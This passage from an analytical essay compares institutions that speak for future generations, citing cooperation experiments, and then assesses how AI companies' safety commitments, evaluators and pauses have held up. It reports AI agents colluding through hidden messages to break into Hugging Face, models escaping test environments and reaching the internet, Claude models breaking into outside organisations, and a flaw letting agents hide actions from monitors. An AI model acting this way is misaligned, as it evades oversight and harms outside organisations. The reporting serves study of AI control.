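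*Institutions for Future Generations* (2016), edited by Iñigo González-Ricoy and Axel Gosseries, compares guardians with other institutional designs, such as quotas for young legislators, a chamber of citizens chosen by lot, and a rule that lets a minority of members delay a law. In this comparison, a guardian only has to do better than the existing arrangement, even if she represents future people imperfectly, since elected politicians also affect people who can never vote them out. Walker similarly says that members of the Senedd already speak for the unborn, some 360,000 of whom will be born in Wales within twenty years (Business News Wales' *Future Generations Commissioner Calls for 'Committee for the Future'*). Most democracies also accept unelected judges and auditors, on the understanding that their powers are limited and that a parliament can change the law they work under.

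The comparison with judges is only partly reassuring. A judge applies a rule that others wrote, and a losing party can appeal, whereas a guardian with a veto over budgets would be applying her own forecast of what people will need in fifty years. A guardian who can only ask questions, publish evidence and demand a reply takes very little power from voters. They and their ministers remain free to ignore her, and the Welsh example suggests that they often will. Parliament can abolish the office, which answers the complaint that nobody can remove the guardian, but that is also how the Israeli and Hungarian offices ended.

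The port city could keep most of the benefit by tying the guardian's one strong power to Thompson's test. She could delay a decision for 90 days, but only if it would permanently close off a choice, as selling the shore would. She could advise on everything else, and the council would have to reply in writing. She would have to publish who had lobbied her and which present-day groups stood to gain from her advice. The council could fix her budget for her whole term before it knew what she would say. Councillors would probably still resent the delay, but they would know when it would end, unlike Shoham's opponents in the Knesset.

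## Do people choose differently when asked to decide for future people?

The port city could ask ordinary residents, instead of a guardian, to decide for people not yet born. Residents could vote on something later residents will need, or argue as if they lived in 2056. Like a guardian, they would be guessing what future people want, but researchers can test whether the exercise changes their choices.

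### Five strangers and a shared pool

In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues recruited Americans online to play a game in groups of five. Each group shared a pool of 100 units, and each player could take up to 20. Taking all 20 earned a dollar, and taking ten earned 50 cents. If the five took 50 units or fewer between them, the pool refilled for the next group. If they took more, it stayed empty, and every later group received only a flat fee of 50 cents. Each group had an 80% chance of being followed by another.

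A player who took ten units instead of 20 gave up 50 cents, and the people who benefited could never repay her. Even so, when players chose separately, 68% took ten or fewer. The pools still ran out because a minority in most groups took far more than their share. Only four of the 18 pools that went on to a second group were full, and no full pool reached the fourth group.

In another version, each player proposed an amount, and all five had to take the median, or middle, proposal. Suppose three players want ten units each and two want 20. If they choose separately, they take 70 units and empty the pool, but if they vote, each takes ten, so the group takes 50 and the pool refills. With this rule, all 20 pools lasted until their games ended.

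Voting helped partly because a group of five needed only three restrained members instead of all five. If 68% of people take ten units and the rest take 20, about 81% of groups will have at least three restrained members, but only about 15% will have five. Voting also reassured people who were willing to hold back but didn't want to be the only ones, and the share proposing ten or fewer units rose to 88%. At that level, about 99% of groups have a restrained majority.

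But voting protects the next group only if most players care about it. In this game, only later groups benefit from restraint, so a selfish player votes to take 20, and three such players can make the other two take 20 as well. In many other games about shared resources, even selfish players vote for restraint, because they benefit when everyone else holds back. Voting also worked less well when players had to give up more. Each ten-unit cut in the safe total lowered the chance that a pool survived by about 15 percentage points.

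The vote also had to bind everyone. When it bound only three of the five players, the other two could still empty the pool, so the three had less reason to hold back. Hauser and colleagues used the players' choices to simulate 15 groups in a row. Pools survived in 84% of the simulations with a fully binding vote but in only 1.5% with a partial one. Five towns on the same bay would face this problem if three agreed to stop removing sand from the dunes that protect them all and the other two carried on.

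In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) repeated the experiment with a safe total of 40 units. Without a vote, 16.7% of the groups that received a full pool refilled it, compared with 87.5% of groups that voted. In another version, players knew only that the safe total lay between 30 and 50, much as city planners know only roughly how fast the sea will rise. Voting still raised the share of groups that refilled the pool from 23.1% to 84.6%.

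The result therefore held up, though Hauser worked on both studies and both recruited players through the same website. The studies differ on why voting works. Balmford and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the median of the choices people made without a vote had applied to everyone. When players knew the limit, this would have raised the share of pools refilled from 19% to only 33%, while real voting raised it to 90%. Most of the gain came from people choosing more restraint once they knew that the others would have to do the same.

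### A speaker for the next group

A vote can't protect future people if most voters don't care about them. In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) tested whether giving one person the job of speaking for future people would help. They put 210 students at Kochi University of Technology in Japan into groups of three. Each group had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money and agree how to share the one they chose.

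Five groups in each chain decided in turn, with earlier groups' choices shown on a whiteboard. The first group could take 3,600 yen (option A) or 2,700 yen (option B). Taking A lowered both sums by 900 yen for the next group, while taking B left them unchanged. Taking B cost each member about 300 yen, or roughly $3.

In seven of the twelve chains, one student in each group drew a card telling her to negotiate on behalf of the groups that would follow. She had no extra vote, and her pay still came from what her group took. Groups with such a representative chose the sustainable option 60% of the time (21 of 35), compared with 28% (7 of 25) for groups without one.

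Besides adding their own vote for restraint, the speakers made their two colleagues more likely to favour option B. Discussions lasted almost six minutes on average in groups with a speaker, compared with three and a half in groups without one. The speaker made the most difference in groups where at least one member had shown little concern for others in a separate test. When all three members were generous, about half the groups chose B with or without a speaker.

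This is promising but fairly weak evidence. The main test treated the 60 groups as independent, but they formed only twelve chains, and the later groups in each chain had seen the earlier choices. The students may also have wanted to please the professors who gave them the role. They could see members of later groups in the waiting room, whereas councillors cannot see people who have not yet been born.

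### Mixed results outside the first experiment

In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021) later tested the idea without a negotiation by having people play a similar game alone. Players first imagined being the next generation and wrote down what they would ask of the present one, then returned to their own position and chose. According to a later review, this made them 15.8% more likely to choose the sustainable option.

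*The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which contains that review, also reports a survey of 950 people in Taiwan. About half the respondents imagined travelling by time machine to 2050, described the air, scenery and daily life there, and returned as representatives of future generations. They then compared four carbon taxes with having no carbon tax. The exercise raised support for each tax by 11 to 13 percentage points.

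Respondents didn't have to pay anything, and three of the four taxes would have returned the money through rebates or cuts in other taxes. The fourth is a better test of willingness to sacrifice, because the treasury would keep the revenue and the economy would be slightly smaller. The exercise raised support for that tax by about as much as for the others. But the comparison group did no imagining, so the increase might have come from thinking about the environment of 2050 for several minutes rather than from speaking for future people.

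Kuo and colleagues also describe failures. In Bangladesh, a speaker for future people affected choices in rural areas but had little effect in cities. Another study found that imagining the future did not make people more willing to donate to environmental groups. Kuo and colleagues suggest that its participants had pictured the future without being told to represent the people living there. This is plausible, but researchers would need to compare the two instructions to confirm it. A further study, covered in Anthropocene's *Climate scientists experiment with connecting people in the present* (2024), found that thinking about future generations made people more willing to make sacrifices for them, but the effect did not appear in men.

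The broadest test, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, covered 63 countries. One of its exercises asked people to write to a child who would read the letter as an adult in about 2055. Writing the letter raised support for climate policies by less than three percentage points. Participants could also do a tedious task to have real trees planted, but none of the study's exercises made them do more of it. So asking people to think about the future can change their opinions a little, but it is less likely to change what they do when acting takes effort.

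### Yahaba's visitors from 2060

Tatsuyoshi Saijo, an economist who worked on the Kochi experiment, proposed using imaginary future generations in public decisions. In *Future Design*, he describes this as a new movement among Japanese researchers. Its best-known trial took place in Yahaba, a town of about 27,000 people in northern Japan.

In 2015 and 2016, a small number of a town's residents met in workshops to plan for 2060. Two groups took part as themselves, and two imagined that they already lived in 2060. The present groups mostly began with current problems, such as shortages of care. The future groups were more willing to propose difficult projects and put more emphasis on the town's landscape and culture. Each present group then negotiated with a future group, and more than half of the measures they agreed on came from the future groups.

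These results cover what people said in a workshop, and the town's own actions are harder to link to the method. The mayor declared Yahaba a "future design town" in 2018, and the town set up a Future Strategy Office the following year. These steps show that the town took the idea seriously, but not that it changed its budget.

The strongest claim for future design is unproven. Popular accounts credit it with persuading residents to accept a 6% rise in water charges to replace ageing pipes, which would mean people agreed to pay real money to address a slow-moving risk. But the town's water office had been meeting residents to discuss its pipes and finances since 2008, years before anyone played a visitor from 2060, and learning about the state of the pipes may have been enough to persuade them. Nobody ran the same meetings in a similar town without the role-play, so its separate effect is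 unknown.

Other Japanese exercises have covered forests, public finances and Kyoto's plans to cut emissions. In one large survey, people who took a future perspective were more willing to accept higher water rates. Most of these studies measured what participants proposed or approved of, and did not track whether those choices made it into a later budget.

### A permanent assembly chosen by lot

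The futures assembly that John and MacAskill propose would turn this kind of exercise into a permanent institution. Its 50 to 250 members would be chosen at random to resemble the population. They would work full-time for about two years on a salary like a national legislator's, choose their own topics and call in experts. John wants them to deal only with the future so that they can build expertise quickly. Their advice would not bind the government.

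No national government has set one up. The nearest precedents are temporary citizens' assemblies, which usually meet at weekends. John and MacAskill point to Ireland's, which began work in 2016. Its recommendations led to the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion, and influenced the country's climate plan. But the government chose which advice to put to voters, and it held no referendum on fixed terms for parliament, which the assembly had favoured.

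The experiments support parts of this design. An explicit instruction to represent future people seemed to help in Kochi, and a majority of ordinary Americans were willing to leave something for the next group. Random selection would also free members from having to win re-election. But the Kochi students spent only a few minutes on one clear choice, and nobody has tested whether the role would still affect people after two years of lobbying and argument about pensions, housing and energy.

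A larger difference is that the groups in these games made the decision themselves, while a cross-section of the public would only advise the government. John and MacAskill argue that a government would damage its reputation by ignoring such advice. They may be right when the advice is popular and newspapers report it. But advice to pay more now for benefits in 2056 is the kind a government would find easiest to leave for its successor.

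### A second chamber and votes for parents

For the more distant future, John and MacAskill tentatively suggest a second chamber of parliament, so that one house looks after people alive today and the other looks after everyone who comes later. A bill would need the approval of both houses. The future house would be made up of citizens chosen by lot, perhaps with some seats for randomly selected experts. Together with an independent research body, it would set measurable long-term targets, and its members would have to justify their decisions by those targets.

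Officials would set members' pensions decades after they left, according to how far the country had met the targets. Alternatively, the future house sitting at that time would judge its predecessors, knowing that a later house would judge it in turn. Members would have to be young enough when chosen that they would live to collect their pensions.

None of the experiments tested this kind of incentive. The speakers in Kochi were paid less when their group held back, but about 70% of them still supported the sustainable option, which suggests that the role can work without a reward. Pensions that depended on flood damage over the next thirty years might also reward luck. With a 2% chance of a flood each year, a member who blocked the mayor's embankment would have about a 55% chance of seeing no flood and receiving the full amount. A target based on how many homes have adequate protection would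 be fairer, but someone would have to decide now what protection will be adequate in thirty years. John adds that public servants want financial security in old age, and that some evidence suggests pay motivates them less than the work itself does.

A simpler option, sometimes called Demeny voting, would give parents extra votes to cast on behalf of children too young to vote. John and MacAskill list the idea as needing more research, and no country uses it in national elections. It would give more weight to people who will still be alive in 2056, but none to those born later. Parents might also use the extra votes for their own immediate interests, such as lower taxes. The pool experiment offers little guidance, since every player had one vote.

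### From fifty cents to a flood barrier

Suppose the port city has 400,000 residents. The $200 million barrier would cost them an average of $500 each, a thousand times what a player in the pool game gave up by taking a fair share. Hauser and colleagues cite evidence that people in other games behave much the same when the stakes are ten times higher, but raising the stakes that much in the pool game would increase the sacrifice to only $5. The game's voting rule also treated all five players alike, while some residents would lose far more than $500 if the barrier took their land. A majority in the city could vote for protection and leave the residents of a few streets to bear much of the cost.

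Real decisions must also be upheld in repeated votes. In the simulations, a restrained majority was so likely that most pools lasted through 15 groups. But if funding for the barrier had a 90% chance of being approved in each yearly budget, it would have only about a 21% chance of being approved 15 years in a row. Kuo and colleagues cite research in which people hesitated to choose the sustainable option because a later group might waste their sacrifice. The same worry can turn residents against a flood levy.

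The port city could ask an assembly chosen by lot to spend several weekends discussing the barrier, with some members assigned to speak for the residents of 2056. The council could promise in advance to put the assembly's proposal to a public vote, and to sign the construction contracts if residents approved a levy to pay for it. The result would then bind everyone, as in the successful version of the game, and a later council would find it expensive to withdraw. An assembly that could only send the council a report would be a much weaker arrangement than the binding one that saved the pools.

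## Which of these mechanisms exist for superintelligence, and have they held?

The port city's planners can read a sea-level gauge every January, even though they don't know how fast the sea will rise. There is no agreed measure of progress toward superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and forecasts of its arrival differ by decades.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys panels of experts, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) that its median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The institute sets a high bar, since the AI would have to outperform about nine in ten professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The AI Futures Project expects much faster change. In its scenario *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives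 around the end of 2027. In April 2026 its researchers estimated that the length of task an AI system can complete doubles every four to four and a half months. If that continued, a system that can do a day's work now could do a month's work in about eighteen months. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, aims to have an AI system that can carry out AI research by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

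Some of this gap comes from definitions, because an automated researcher could exist well before an AI that beats professionals at everything. The rest is real disagreement, which makes postponement easy to defend. An official who would rather not spend money can cite the expert who predicts the latest date.

Averaging the forecasts doesn't solve the problem. Suppose preparations take five years, and half the experts expect superintelligence in two years and the other half in 24. The average is 13 years, so the official may think she can wait eight years to start. If the first group is right, she is already three years late. Waiting for the experts to agree doesn't solve it either, because they are most likely to agree once the technology is almost here.

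### Preparations that cannot wait

A more respectable reason for delay is that advanced AI might prepare better than people can. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) accept this for many problems. They think AI that can do research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, bringing new weapons of mass destruction and new ways for autocrats to hold power. But some of these dangers would arrive before AI could help, and some solutions take years to set up.

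One example from Moorhouse and MacAskill is the influence of AI researchers. Companies need these researchers, who could jointly refuse to work for any company that crossed certain lines. They will lose most of that influence once AI can do their jobs, so this option, like the port city's strip of shore, may disappear long before the main harm. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare waiting for certainty to buying home insurance after smoke has started coming under the kitchen door.

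Greg Colbourn objected in an online comment that the paper assumes people will be able to control superintelligence. If they can't, he argued, the other preparations are useless and only a moratorium will help. Moorhouse replied that this depends on how likely an AI takeover is. Someone who puts the chance at 60% should worry about it a great deal, but the other preparations would still matter in the remaining 40% of cases.

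Colbourn also doubts "if-then commitments", in which a company promises to take some action, such as stopping, if it detects a specified danger. He says that by the time anyone has confirmed the danger, it may be too late for the promised action. AI companies have tried several kinds of advance promise, and two of them have a long enough record to examine.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

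In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, a problem it called superalignment. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over four years. This amounted to a reserved budget, because the team couldn't run large experiments without chips and the company's product teams wanted the same ones.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune's Jeremy Kahn reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that managers had repeatedly refused its requests and that it had never received close to 20%. The sources were anonymous, but their account fits Leike's public complaint, and OpenAI has not published figures showing that it kept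 the promise.

The wording made the pledge hard to enforce. OpenAI didn't say how it would spread the computing power over the four years, so nobody could show in a given month that it was behind. The pledge was also for a share of the computing power the company had in 2023. If a company's total tripled every year, 20% of its 2023 computing power would be only about a quarter of 1% of its total by 2027. Norway's guideline avoids this problem because it applies a percentage to the fund's current value. The same managers who made OpenAI's pledge also decided which team got chips each week.

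Newer pledges are in dollars. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Stating that expectation doesn't set any money aside. For Anthropic, the minimum averages $200 million a year, about 0.3% of its revenue at its recent rate. The company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi).

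### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and matched each with safeguards. The company promised to stop training or releasing more powerful models if it reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. A new version of the policy dropped this promise in February 2026. Anthropic argued that its stopping would not make the world safer if competitors kept going, as thezvi explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

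The shared-pool experiments support part of this argument, since a vote that bound only some players rarely saved the pool, but a rule that bound everyone usually did. Anthropic withdrew its own promise before any such rule existed, which makes it harder for rivals to trust its next one.

The original policy changed some behaviour. Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards under it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their own frameworks, and California and New York put the idea of a safety framework into law. But the policy fails the second test, because its central promise lasted less than two and a half years. The promise was a weak commitment device because Anthropic could rewrite the policy at any time, and the main consequences would be criticism and lost trust.

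The current version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relies more on public disclosure. Anthropic aims to report on risks every three to six months and keep a public list of safety goals. Its executives, board and outside trust review major advances in capability. In a second post on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls the policy a plan of action that the company can change at any time.

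A company may still meet a goal that it is free to change. In February Anthropic set a target of building, by January 2027, an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme. It finished in October, nearly three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Anthropic judged the result itself, and the project dealt with safeguards against people misusing AI, which are easier to test than whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

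### A threshold that may have come late

The policy still contains a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which is the closest thing to a measure of progress towards superintelligence. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the threshold as the point at which AI assistance doubles the pace of progress. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

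Declaring the threshold met on the basis of a forecast is sensible because it leaves time to prepare, but Anthropic may still have been late. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If they had, the warning came almost four months late. Because progress was running at twice its old speed, that is equivalent to about eight months at the earlier rate.

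Measurement is part of the difficulty. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the increase to AI. A doubling falls inside that range, so careful people could disagree about whether the pace had doubled. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the company had crossed the threshold.

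METR said that Anthropic's public risk report had understated how much the company's AI development had accelerated, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders can't settle whether METR is right because Anthropic removed some of the evidence from METR's published findings. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risk that worried METR (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). His concern is reasonable, but withholding this information also protects Anthropic's business.

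The company also controls the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, listed an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since its previous report. Revising a threshold can correct a mistake, but the port city wouldn't let a contractor who wanted to delay the barrier move the marks on the harbour gauge. Because the policy no longer includes the promise to pause, Anthropic can announce that it has met the threshold and keep training.

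### Trustees, directors and founders

Anthropic also has an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, with the legal power to elect and remove a majority of its board. The Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*). Investors who buy shares when the company goes public will therefore find it hard to force managers to put quarterly profits first.

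The trust is less able to stop a particular project. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. If the trustees thought a training run was too dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors to act, or replace them and wait for the new directors to act. The run might finish before then. On thezvi's reading of the company's filing, the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust.

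Anthropic has planned for the trust to last. Once most of the founders have gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so no one can replace the whole board at once. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would still have to follow the company's public-benefit rules even if someone else gained control of the trust's special share. These rules help the trust meet the second test. On the first test, there is no public example of the trust reversing a safety decision, and the trust was already in place when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

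OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which the company says can delay a model's release until OpenAI has dealt with safety concerns. Its members are directors of the company whose products they review. The public record doesn't show whether the committee was responsible for any of OpenAI's decisions in 2026, so its effectiveness is hard to judge.

OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss its chief executive but could not make the dismissal last. In November 2023 the board, which then answered to a nonprofit, dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him then left the board. The dispute was not clearly about safety, but it shows that a board cannot easily use its right to dismiss an executive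 if the staff, whose shares depend on the company's success, will leave too.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have less power than a board, but they have produced the clearest evidence of a company changing its practice. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher inside OpenAI. They found a flaw that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this (The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*). The groups gave OpenAI a 61-page report but published only a broad summary, and they could not tell readers what the company had removed.

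In September Anthropic promised to let evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with access limited to agreed models, periods and questions |
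| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type | Chooses its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour are good enough | Six weeks, with a longer study planned for 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |

This is more outside scrutiny than OpenAI has accepted before, but it falls short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed work was narrower. None of the four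 will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though this is one of the first things an ordinary auditor would check.

Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, said he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He said he had asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. He may have a grievance, but the signed terms support his account.

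Some of those terms are better than they were in the summer. OpenAI agreed not to withhold data from Apollo simply because it was unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Apollo can also say when a redaction weakens its conclusions, so readers will know that something is missing, though they may be unable to check the evidence.

Anthropic will directly fund its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. NASA's safety offices had a similar conflict of interest when the programmes they judged paid for their work. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. Anthropic is also discussing trials with nonprofits that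 would use their own funding.

### A voluntary accord and a state audit

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading. An executive order on the same day told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" as far as the law allows, so the accord covers today's models as well as later ones.

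Six AI companies signed a one-page accord that commits them to four layers of control. Each will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and a company that ignores it breaks no law.

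The accord could still have some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cited it when announcing the four evaluators. But Altman had made his stronger promise 17 days before the signing, so the accord probably didn't cause the arrangement. It may even have given OpenAI an easier standard to meet. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or method of testing, so each company can choose an evaluator and negotiate what that evaluator sees. Avani Desai asks, fairly, who will audit the auditors, though she runs Schellman, an assessment firm that sells this kind of work (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*).

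Illinois law will require annual audits of major AI developers from 2028. A developer can't end that duty by rewriting its own policy, a clear advantage over the promises OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2023. The law is untested, and the value of an audit will depend on the standard auditors apply and what a developer must do if it fails. For example, an audit that checks whether a company follows its own safety policy would achieve little if that policy were weak.

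OpenAI hopes to have its automated AI researcher by March 2028, when the first year of Illinois audits will barely have begun. If it meets that date, the first audits may come too late to affect how the company builds the system. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect the technology to take longer, which would give the state more than twenty years to improve the audits before it arrives.

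Congress could also override state laws before then. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with legislators would have overridden significant parts of these laws and appeared to stop states from blocking dangerous uses of AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company by listing sacrifices it had made for safety, including its support for California's law. A single federal rule might well be better than fifty state ones if it were at least as strong. A weaker one could remove the states' protections before anyone had learned whether they worked.

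Courts can act sooner, but only once something has gone wrong, and a lawsuit cannot undo a disaster. In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and said the company put growth ahead of safety. No court has ruled on these claims yet. A large penalty could make AI companies more careful, much as a well-priced insurance premium would.

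### Why OpenAI paused in August and September

AI companies stopped some of their work while these arrangements were still being developed. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them joined the attack.

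On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI said it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards. Other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

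A second pause, covering training of OpenAI's most capable models, began in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company had teams of AI agents try to escape its closed test environments, and they found several previously unknown ways out. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). It announced the restart on 23 October (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

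After finding that Claude models had broken into outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic halted external tests of this kind and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

All three pauses changed what companies did, so they pass the first test more clearly than most of the promises. It is less clear whether the companies had prepared for them. A threshold set in advance would specify what to measure, which work must stop, and who decides when it can restart. The port city's rule for the barrier meets most of these requirements, since it names a sea level, an official and a deadline.

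OpenAI's August pause comes closest. It followed both the break-in and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework (Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*). OpenAI had defined that level long before, and the framework calls for safeguards during development once a model reaches it. The threshold therefore probably contributed to the pause, although the break-in had already given the company a strong reason to act. The September pause and Anthropic's were reactions to incidents.

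A company that stops within days of an accident and fixes the cause is behaving better than NASA did during the years when foam kept hitting the shuttle. But reacting after an accident would fail against a system capable enough to cause irreversible harm the first time it escaped, or to hide that it had escaped. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume, and the public learned of the restart three weeks later.

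The pauses weaken one argument for abandoning advance promises. Anthropic had dropped its pledge partly because competition made stopping alone seem pointless, yet within seven months both it and its main rival had stopped some of their work. These pauses were short and partial, so neither company fell far behind, and they don't show that a company would stop for a year. In September, Amodei publicly called on the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, but Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not. According to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus suggests that the company won't slow down alone. Nobody has yet agreed on what would trigger a joint pause or who would check that everyone had stopped.

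### Does superintelligence distract from present harms?

Some critics think institutions already give superintelligence too much attention. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates the effects of automated systems, makes this case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). The group takes long-term risks seriously but objects to treating superintelligence as inevitable. Once people assume it is coming, they ask how to control it and stop asking whether anyone should build it. Meanwhile, AI systems discriminate against people, spread false information about elections, and use large amounts of water and energy.

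Loi and colleagues also object to the arithmetic. Multiplying even a 1% chance of human extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people gives a result that outweighs any harm to those alive now. The probability is only a guess, since nobody has seen a superintelligence, but the calculation makes it look like a measurement. Rights and dignity are hard to express as numbers, so they tend to be left out of the comparison. Loi and colleagues add that this reasoning suits AI companies, which can appear responsible by funding research on a distant catastrophe while avoiding blame for what their products do today.

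The objection about arithmetic is a good one, but a city doesn't need that arithmetic to protect itself from a flood. Ordinary estimates of damage over eighty years were enough to justify building the barrier. Giving a risk standing also limits the resources that go to it. A company that reserves 20% of its computing power for one problem still has 80% for everything else, whereas an expected-value calculation with an enormous number could justify using all the computing power on that problem. Moorhouse, replying to Colbourn, made a similar point from the other side of the debate, arguing that although a car crash on the way to a wedding would ruin all the other preparations, the couple shouldn't spend almost the whole budget on car safety.

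One test also found evidence against the claim that distant risks displace present ones. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about AI catastrophes made people more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about bias or misinformation. But the experiments measured public opinion, while Loi and colleagues are mainly concerned with money and political access. They note that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. It is unknown whether some of that money would otherwise have gone to present harms.

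Present harms and the risks of superintelligence overlap more clearly now than when AlgorithmWatch published its paper. The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 harmed a real company and gave researchers evidence about how AI agents might escape control later. Independent access to AI companies, public reporting of incidents and protection for employees who raise concerns would all help with present harms even if superintelligence never arrived. Loi and colleagues also argue for building institutions that can face "whatever future arrives". The two concerns conflict more over research that is useful only if superintelligence arrives, such as methods for supervising a system smarter than any person. A government funding that research has to decide how much of its budget to risk on it when expert forecasts for superintelligence range from a few years to several decades away.

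## Why have states not agreed binding rules on autonomous weapons?

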